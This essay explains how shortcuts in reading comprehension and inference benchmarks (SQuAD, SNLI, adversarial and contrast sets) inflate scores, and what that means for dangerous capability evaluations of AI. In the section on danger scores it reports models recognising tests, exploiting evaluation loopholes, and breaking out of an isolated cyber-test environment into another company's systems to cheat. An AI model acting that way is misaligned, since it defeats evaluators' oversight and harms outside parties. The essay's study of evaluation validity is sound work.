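# What Shortcuts in Reading Comprehension Tests Teach About Testing AI for Dangerous Capabilities

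## What did "human parity" in reading mean, and what do dangerous capability tests claim?

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. In a reading comprehension benchmark, each task is a passage and a question about it. AI developers now run broadly similar tests to judge whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or carry out long tasks without supervision. In both settings, people infer an ability from a score. The inference fails when a system has a shortcut, meaning a way of getting the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

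Researchers documented many such shortcuts in language tests in the late 2010s, around the time two companies announced that their systems had matched or beaten people at reading. Applying that experience to dangerous capability tests requires knowing what the companies had actually shown.

### The SQuAD test and its two scores

The companies based their claims on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) picked 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia, split them into paragraphs, and hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker read a paragraph, typed up to five questions about it, and highlighted the answer to each in the text. The researchers asked workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. The dataset has 107,785 questions, most for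 training systems and about a tenth for the final test, which Stanford kept secret.

Because the workers highlighted their answers, every answer is a span, a run of consecutive words in the paragraph. For example, a passage on precipitation includes the phrase "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". A system taking the test only has to choose where in the paragraph the answer starts and ends.

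Spans are easy to score by machine, and SQuAD has two metrics. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers that people gave, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the words in the reference answer that the system found:

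F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". Both of the system's words are in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The reference has four words, not counting "the", so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is therefore (2 × 1 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is zero. Most questions in the test have three reference answers, and the scoring program uses whichever gives the highest score, so if one worker had highlighted "monsoon trough", the system would get full marks on both metrics.

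### What happened in January 2018

Stanford University keeps a public leaderboard for SQuAD, with these entries for the two systems and for people:

| | Date | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia, r-net+ | 3 January 2018 | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| Alibaba, SLQA+ | 5 January 2018 | 82.440 | 88.607 |
| Human score | – | 82.304 | 91.221 |

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives the size of the test as 9,533 questions, so Microsoft's system beat the human score by only about 33 questions and Alibaba's by about 13. On F1, both were still more than two and a half points behind. In *(Textual) Question Answering*, a 2019 lecture for Stanford students, Manning described F1 as the primary metric and the more reliable one, since it depends less on choosing exactly the same span as the human annotator. The first system on the leaderboard with an F1 above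 the human figure, also from Microsoft, is dated 26 September 2018. "Human parity" in January therefore meant parity on only the stricter and more erratic of the two measures.

The announcements were less careful. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for natural language processing, spoke of "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alizila, the company's news site. Alibaba said it had been first, dating its result to 11 January and Microsoft's to the day after, but these dates do not match the leaderboard's. WTKR's *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018) told readers that "the robots are coming, and they can read", and that Luo expected the technology to reduce the need for people in customer service. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg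 story, reported that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset, including the part developers use to train their systems.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, praised the result but wrote that computers were "still a long way" from reading general text as people do, the Associated Press reported in *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018). In an example from the same story, Microsoft's system was asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in the 2015 season. It named Josh Norman, who had four, although Kurt Coleman had seven according to the passage.

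SQuAD's creators welcomed the scores and were open about how little the test covered. One of them told a reporter that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder", a remark that the British fact-checker Full Fact repeated in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). Five months after the announcements, Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that the systems were "still far from true language understanding". They blamed this partly on SQuAD's design. Every question was supposed to have an answer in the paragraph, so a system could pick the span that looked most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it. Jia and Liang had already shown in 2017 that adding a distracting sentence could mislead such systems.

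Their remedy was SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that look answerable but are not. A system has to recognize these and abstain. A strong system with an F1 of 85.8 on the old test scored 66.3 on the new one after retraining. People scored 89.5 on the new test, and a program that always abstained scored 48.9.

Manning listed further limits. The test has no yes-or-no questions and no counting. The workers wrote their questions while looking at the passage, so the wording of question and answer overlaps more than it would if they had been looking for information they didn't have. Very few questions require combining facts from several sentences. He still thought SQuAD a clean and well-targeted dataset, which seems fair, since its makers wanted a benchmark for comparing machine learning methods. The problem was that people treated its scores as a measure of "reading" in the everyday sense.

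### Where the human score came from

The human score on SQuAD is a composite of answers from many hurried people, with one person's answer used for each question. To check their data, Rajpurkar and colleagues had collected at least two more answers to each test question from other crowdworkers. They paid $9 an hour and suggested a pace of five questions in two minutes, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents per question. To calculate the human score, they treated the second answer to each question as a system's output and marked it against the remaining answers.

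This procedure puts people at a disadvantage. With three answers on file, a system gets credit for matching any of them, while the human answer can match only the other two. Full Fact found a case involving the home of the Scottish Parliament, where one worker had answered "Edinburgh" and two had answered "Scottish Parliament building". If "Edinburgh" is used as the human answer, it is marked wrong, but a system that answers "Edinburgh" is marked right because it can match that worker's answer.

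Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that human "errors" came mostly from including or leaving out inessential words, as with the monsoon trough, and seldom from real disagreement. A system trained on some 87,000 examples can learn where workers usually cut a phrase, while an individual worker, without those examples, highlights what seems sensible. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the Associated Press that it was not possible to do better than people on such a test, "because people are defining what's correct".

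Rajpurkar and colleagues themselves said in 2018 that the original human score was probably too low. For SQuAD 2.0, they took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question, and the human exact match was 86.9. About half of those questions have no answer, so this figure is not directly comparable with the original one. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) made the same criticism of the original method and suggested that low pay may also have lowered people's scores.

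The human score was itself unstable. In the first release of SQuAD it was 77.0 on exact match. By April 2017, when Rajpurkar explained the test in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, it was 82.3 for the revised version. *NewsQA* (2016) used a different method and reported a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, compared with the 90.5 that SQuAD's creators had measured. Measured against 80.7, an IBM system on the leaderboard would have beaten people in January 2017, a year before the headlines. Changes in the data or the method moved the human score by five or ten points, far more than Microsoft's lead of 0.346.

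So the January results cannot show that machines had become better readers than people, even on these paragraphs. But the weak human baseline is only part of the problem. A fairer human score would probably have only delayed parity, by months or a few years, since the best system on the leaderboard had reached 90.6 on exact match and 95.7 on F1 by July 2021. It also would not have shown whether the systems were reading.

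### From reading scores to danger scores

That remaining doubt concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, states that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Shortcuts are one cause of low validity. If a paragraph contains a single date and the question begins with "when", a program can return the date and be correct without processing anything else. Its answer is the same as that of someone who read the paragraph, so counting correct answers, however carefully, cannot distinguish the two.

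A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do serious harm or help someone do it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), frames the question as what a model enables a particular actor to do. The actor may be a novice, an expert, a state or, in some cases, the model itself. The baseline should be what that actor could already do with existing tools.

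In biology, an evaluator might ask a model how to troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure with a virus and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. A typical cyber test checks whether the model can break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve hidden text. An autonomy test checks whether the model can finish, without help, a software job that would take a skilled person several hours.

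Developers set thresholds for such tests to decide in advance which results would call for stronger safeguards, tighter security or a delayed release. They set these out in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

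A capability threshold can differ considerably from the tests used to check it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades these frameworks, reproduces one developer's thresholds. The biology threshold is a model that enables a person with only introductory training to develop a biological weapon. One of the tests for it scores a model's answers to questions about weapons development against the ability of experts. The cyber threshold is the automation of powerful attacks that could cause critical damage, and the first test for it is the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. The developer had not said what score on these tests would trigger safeguards, so the reviewers gave it 10 percent for numerical thresholds.

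Interpreting dangerous capability results takes a longer inference than the headline writers of 2018 made. They inferred from correct answer spans that a model could read. An evaluator has to infer from correct answers what the model knows, then what a person could do with the model, and then whether that could lead to harm, given that the person also needs materials, money and time. Developers also use a human baseline when they report that a model has outscored experts, so readers again need to know who the experts were and how hard they tried.

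Mistakes also do more harm here. If a model gets a high biology score through a shortcut, its developer may restrict a harmless product and waste scarce attention on it. A low score can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Taking a shortcut can itself show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as hacking, even if the score is unreliable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cyber test had broken out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems, where, as CSIS recounts, they obtained information that helped them cheat.

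If a high score on a reading comprehension test did not show that a machine could read, what does a high score on a dangerous capability test show about danger?

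## How can a system pass a reading test without reading the text?

One way to find out whether a test requires reading is to remove the text and see who still passes. Researchers tried this on people long before they tried it on machines. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, gave undergraduates reading questions from the American college entrance exam without the passages. The students still scored well above chance. *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993), published by ETS, which produced the exam, acknowledged that people can answer some questions this way even on carefully constructed tests.

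Around 2018 several groups did the same with AI systems. They trained and scored a system with part of every item hidden, which researchers call a partial-input baseline. If such a system does much better than guessing, the visible part must contain clues to the answer. The most striking results came from natural language inference, a simpler task than SQuAD.

### How the answers leaked into the sentences

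Each item in a natural language inference test is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The system has to treat the premise as true and choose one of three labels for the hypothesis. "Entailment" means the hypothesis is definitely true, "contradiction" means it is definitely false, and "neutral" means it could be either.

The best-known dataset, Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI), has about 570,000 pairs. Its makers showed crowdworkers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. A successor, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

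*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which replaces the woman and the men with a vague head count. The neutral hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a purpose that the caption neither supports nor rules out. For contradiction, the worker used a negation, writing "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

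All three answers are correct, but thousands of workers, writing quickly, used the same few tricks. To get an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To get a neutral sentence, they added a reason or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". To get a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or "sleeping", because someone who is asleep is not doing whatever the photo shows. Even "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos were of dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the neutral hypotheses had nine words or more, while 60 percent of the entailments had seven or fewer.

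The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts. To find the words that gave away a label, they used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

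PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Dividing p(word, label) by p(word) gives the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the label's share of the whole dataset, which is about a third in SNLI. A word that is equally common under all three labels has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 99.7 percent of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. That gives a ratio of 0.997 / 0.333, or about 3, and a PMI of about 1.1 using the natural logarithm, which is almost the maximum with three equally common labels.

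A word that occurs only once is always perfectly associated with one label, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every word's count for each label to avoid overrating rare words. If a word occurs three times, always in contradictions, its counts become 103, 100 and 100, and the share of contradictions is only 34 percent. If it occurs 3,000 times, always in contradictions, the share is still 94 percent.

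No single word reveals the answer to many of the items. None of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2 percent of the contradictions. A person checking items one at a time would probably notice nothing wrong, but a program trained on half a million examples can combine many small clues.

### Scores without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how well the clues together predicted the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. This classifier, called a hypothesis-only baseline, used only single words and pairs of adjacent words from the hypothesis. It chose the right label for 67.0 percent of SNLI test items, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common label. It also did well on both MultiNLI test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training data ("matched") and one with different kinds ("mismatched").

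They then used the classifier to divide each test into "easy" items, which it had labeled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not. Finally, they trained three of the best systems of the time in the normal way, with both sentences, and scored them on each part. The strongest was the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN).

| Percent correct | Commonest label | Hypothesis only | DIIN, all items | DIIN, easy items | DIIN, hard items |
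|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

DIIN's overall score on SNLI is an average of its scores on the two parts, weighted by their size. Easy items make up 67 percent of the test and hard items 33 percent:

0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 = 62.6 + 24.0 = 86.6

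That matches the reported 86.5 except for rounding. The overall score therefore depends on how many giveaway sentences the crowdworkers wrote. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, the same system would have scored about 83.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The 21-point gap is good evidence of some reliance, but it probably overstates the amount, since hypotheses that break the usual pattern may be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording or a doubtful label. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard item wrong by construction, yet DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it must have been using something besides the patterns that classifier uses.

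Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their hypothesis-only system did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and no better on the other four. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset.

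The system succeeded for different reasons on different datasets. One dataset was built by automatically replacing words in existing sentences, which produced false hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations". The system seems to have learned to spot the bad grammar. In samples of 50 hypotheses that it labeled correctly, 88 percent of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of the others. Another dataset asked whether the participants in an event had certain properties, such as being sentient. The system scored 86.6 percent without the premise, higher than the best published result with it, 80.6 percent. It had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. That is knowledge about the world, and Poliak and colleagues hesitated to call it wrong, although it defeats the purpose of a test about the relation between two sentences.

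Labels are even easier to guess from the hypothesis alone when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowdworkers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the original SNLI instructions and had them write new hypotheses for part of the dataset. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to such tasks. These classifiers scored between 86 and 96 percent on the machine-written versions, compared with 72 percent on the human one. GPT-4 often wrote contradictions by saying that the people were swimming. "Swimming" occurred 16,281 times in the 133,629 training pairs with GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92 percent of the time the label was contradiction.

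### Reading comprehension with a part missing

In reading comprehension, researchers can hide either the question or the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did both on five popular benchmarks. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only version, they replaced the passage with gibberish and scattered the possible answers through it. These are some of their results, with F1 for SQuAD and percent correct for the others:

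| | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

Kaushik and Lipton used different systems for different rows, so scores are comparable only within a row. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a story, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. When the missing word was a verb or preposition, the system did slightly better without the story. The rest of a sentence often determines which preposition fits. On bAbI, a set of artificial stories, systems given only the passage, without the question, got more than half the answers right in 14 of 20 tasks.

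SQuAD, the test behind the parity headlines, came out best. Kaushik and Lipton called it "unusually carefully-designed". Without the passage, a system had almost no chance of choosing the right span, and without the question, it had no way to pick among many spans. So the January 2018 scores can't be explained simply by systems ignoring the passage or the question.

### What a failed baseline leaves open

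SQuAD could still have shortcuts, because a partial-input baseline can find only clues that lie entirely within the part it receives. In the earlier example, the paragraph contains a single date and the question begins with "when". The question-only baseline doesn't receive the date, and the paragraph-only baseline doesn't receive the word "when", so neither would find this shortcut.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made this point with deliberately absurd datasets. In one, they copied every SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A system that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a system that also sees the premise only has to copy it.

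A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so they built another dataset that defeats both premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis. For example, when the premise has A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. When the premise has C, D means entailment, B means contradiction and F means neutral. Every code word goes with all three labels equally often, so neither code word predicts the label on its own, but the two together determine it.

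Real datasets have milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only system on SNLI that scored 70.1 percent. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6. The gain equals 15 percent of the items the first system had failed, which a researcher would have classed as hard. In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the extra word is "camera". The system correctly chose contradiction, apparently because people in the training captions smile at cameras. It could not have inferred this from the premise, because it saw only the last noun, though the answer may be a reasonable guess about photographs.

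Researchers still wrongly conclude that a test requires reading the whole input because models fail when given only part of it. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an inference test about Southeast Asian culture, on which models given only the hypothesis scored between 21 and 29 percent, below the 33 percent expected by chance. The paper reasonably infers that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts, but it also infers that the dataset requires reasoning over both sentences, which does not follow.

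### Why deleting the easy items does not clean a test

Gururangan and colleagues warned that trying to fix a dataset by deleting the items a baseline answers correctly can create new artifacts. For example, about 83 percent of SNLI hypotheses containing the word "no" are contradictions, according to Liu and colleagues. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 such hypotheses, 830 of them contradictions, and a classifier labels all 1,000 as contradictions. Researchers then delete the 830 it got right. The remaining 170 are all entailments or neutral, so "no", which used to suggest contradiction, now rules it out with certainty.

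Deletion also removes material that a system should learn from. The word "animal" is a clue to entailment partly because dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues therefore preferred balancing such words across the labels to removing them.

Balancing has limits too. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates them with a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a system can memorize the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Researchers could balance pairs of words as well, then triples, and so on. If they balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, no system could learn anything from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky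 left open whether there is a point in between that removes all the shortcuts but leaves enough to learn from.

Filtering has tended to remove the clues that current systems can use but leave others that later systems can. In HellaSwag, a commonsense test from 2019, systems choose the most likely continuation of a short description. An early GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and the test includes only those that a classifier could not easily tell from the real one. The best system at first scored 47 percent, and within about two years another reached 93 percent.

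In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the descriptions from HellaSwag or replaced them with filler Latin. About 68 percent of the models' answers stayed the same. In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 was right about 92 percent of the time with the description and 70 percent without it, while guessing would give 25 percent. Many wrong endings are bad English by current standards. One recommends replacing a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". The description added 22 points to Qwen's score, so the test has some value, but a model can answer most questions correctly by choosing the most natural sentence.

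### What a successful baseline leaves open

A successful baseline shows that a system could pass without the whole item, but not that the systems at the top of the leaderboard passed that way. The baseline is a different system, trained from scratch on incomplete items, so it could pass only by using the clues in them. A student who has to take a reading test without the passages will look for hints in the questions, but may well read the passages if they are provided.

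In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on SNLI in the normal way, and it scored 91 percent. They then picked test items that simple baselines had answered correctly and rewrote each premise by hand so that the label changed, without changing the hypothesis. In one item, the original premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

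A system that looked only at the hypothesis would give the old answer and get nearly all of these items wrong. RoBERTa got about 73 percent right, averaged over six kinds of change with 50 items each. Its score was highest, at 90 percent, on items changed from contradiction to entailment and lowest, at 42 percent, on items changed from neutral to entailment. So it was certainly using the premise. But the paper's title goes a little too far, because 73 percent is well short of 91 and RoBERTa got more than half of the neutral-to-entailment items wrong. In the text, Srikanth and Rudinger are more careful and describe partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs".

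How much a system relies on the clues also depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) used a cruder change that requires no manual editing. They swapped each premise for a random one from the same dataset, so the two sentences were unrelated and the right label was nearly always neutral. They then counted how often a model changed its answer on items it had originally labeled entailment or contradiction. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset, the models did so at least 97 percent of the time. On MultiNLI, the figure for twelve models ranged from 47 to 82 percent. In the remaining cases, the model still labeled the pair entailment or contradiction, even though the new premise was unrelated to the hypothesis.

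On SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions, models changed their answers more than 97 percent of the time when they were given a random paragraph instead of the right one. This confirms that they used the paragraph, but not that they understood it. Elazar and colleagues point out that a system that only looks for shared words would also change its answers, since a random paragraph has few words in common with the question.

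Answering without the full item can itself take skill. Researchers who removed the passages from the SAT found that students who did well without them also tended to have high verbal scores, and concluded that the test largely measured something other than reading comprehension. Others objected that answering without the passages could take skill too, while Katz and colleagues defended the conclusion in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. The correlation fits either view, because a good reader may also be good at working out what a missing passage contained.

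Current AI models can do something similar. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56 percent on grade-school science. The researchers then studied 180 of the reasoning traces that three of the models wrote before answering. In some, the models used plain shortcuts. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. In others, the models tried to reconstruct the question. These reconstructions matched the real question 83 percent of the time when the model answered correctly and 9 percent of the time when it answered wrongly.

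Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and the models' training data may have included some of the questions. Still, working out a hidden question from the answer options and then answering it requires much of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. This makes a high score from the options alone hard to interpret, including on the multiple-choice biology questions that evaluators use.

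The ordinary test score does not show how a model works either. Elazar and colleagues trained T5-large on MultiNLI, and it scored 89.3 percent. When they swapped the premises, the model kept its original answer in more than a quarter of cases. After they trained it again with mismatched pairs added to the data, it changed its answer in 99.7 percent of swapped cases, while its ordinary test score was still 89.3 percent.

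## Do systems still answer correctly when the text is changed?

Elazar and colleagues replaced premises with random ones, which shows whether a system uses the premise at all. Researchers make more careful changes to find out how the system uses it. They have added a sentence that should not affect the answer, edited items so that the right answer changes, and written new items on which a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer.

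### A distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen published systems on SQuAD questions after adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the right answer stayed the same. Such items form an adversarial set, a collection of test items altered or chosen so that systems relying on shortcuts fail.

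One of the paragraphs is about the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. It says that Peyton Manning became the oldest quarterback to play in one at 39, breaking the record of John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question asks for the quarterback who "was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII". A system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

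They made such sentences with a procedure called AddSent, which has four steps:

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. In the example, 38 became 37, "Super" became "Champ" and XXXIII became XXXIV.
2. The program chooses a false answer of the same type as the right one. It has a fixed false answer for each of 26 types, and for a person the answer is Jeff Dean.
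3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The statements from step 3 can be strange. The question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" produced the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." A crowdworker probably added the jersey number to the Super Bowl sentence to make sense of a quarterback who "was 37".

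Up to five versions of a sentence survive step 4. AddSent tries each on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. On 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the average F1 of the sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The system with the best ordinary score fell from 81.1 to 39.4. Jia and Liang looked more closely at the questions that four systems had answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. In 96.6 percent of these cases, the wrong answer came from the added sentence.

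People also did worse on the altered items, with an F1 of 79.5 compared with 92.6 on the originals. But AddSent keeps the worst result from several attempts, so it also counts ordinary mistakes, and only 27.3 percent of people's new errors came from the added sentence. A variant called AddOneSent is fairer to both people and systems because it adds one of the approved sentences at random, without testing it first. On AddOneSent, people's F1 fell 3.4 points to 89.2, while the average for the sixteen systems fell almost 29 points to 46.6.

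The systems seem to have picked a span of the right type near words from the question. They did best when the question repeated the paragraph's wording. Of the questions that BiDAF still answered correctly, 41.5 percent shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0 percent of those it now got wrong.

In another variant, AddAny, the added words do not have to form a sentence. A program starts with ten random common words. At each position in turn, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever lowers the system's expected F1 the most. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. It cut the average F1 of four systems from 75.7 to 6.7. Jia and Liang did not try AddAny on people, since the search takes too many attempts, but they checked 100 of the sequences that had misled BiDAF and found none that contradicted the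 right answer.

AddAny's lower scores are weaker evidence about reading, however, because the search mostly finds peculiarities of one system. The sequences it found for BiDAF cut BiDAF's F1 to 2.7, but Match-LSTM, a different system, still scored 48.8 on them, compared with 71.4 on the original paragraphs. AddSent's sentences carried over to another system much better. Match-LSTM scored 32.7 on those chosen to mislead BiDAF and 27.3 on those chosen to mislead Match-LSTM itself, which suggests that the systems shared a weakness.

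Jia and Liang also tried to fix the weakness by training BiDAF on paragraphs with distracting sentences. Its F1 on the AddSent items rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and changed the false answers, for example replacing Jeff Dean with Charles Babbage as the false answer for a person. On these new items, the retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned shortcuts that worked on the original adversarial set, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting Jeff Dean as an answer.

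### Small edits that change the answer

AddSent keeps the right answer the same and tests whether the system is distracted. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead had experts, in most cases the dataset's creators, edit test items in small ways that usually change the right answer. A contrast set is a group of these near-identical items. Because the edits are small, most of the accidental clues in the original remain, and a system that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer.

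In MATRES, one of the datasets, systems must decide which of two events in a news report happened first. One original sentence is "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the right answer is that she was picked first. One edited version moves the clause about being picked to the front of the sentence, which leaves the answer the same. Another replaces "once" with "before", which changes the right answer to say that she followed the normal progression first.

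Suppose a system ignores the small words and answers from general knowledge that people join an organization before they progress in it. It gets the original and the first edited version right and the second one wrong. Ordinary accuracy would give it two thirds of the marks. Gardner and colleagues also used a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which gives credit only if the system gets every item in the set right, including the original:

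contrast consistency = sets with every item right / all sets

On this set the system gets nothing.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a system on each that was at or near the best of its time. They also tested themselves on four of the datasets, making sure that nobody answered items they had edited. The scores for original and edited items are percent correct or F1, depending on the dataset:

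| Dataset and task | System, original | System, edited | System, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions on a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – | – |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
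| NLVR2: is a sentence about two photos true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – | – |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | – | – |
| Quoref: whom does a pronoun refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| UD English: grammatical structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | – | – |

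The systems lost between 5 and 26 points on the edited items, and people lost between 0.4 and 6.8. On Quoref, people also found the edited items harder, so the added difficulty may explain part of the system's drop there.

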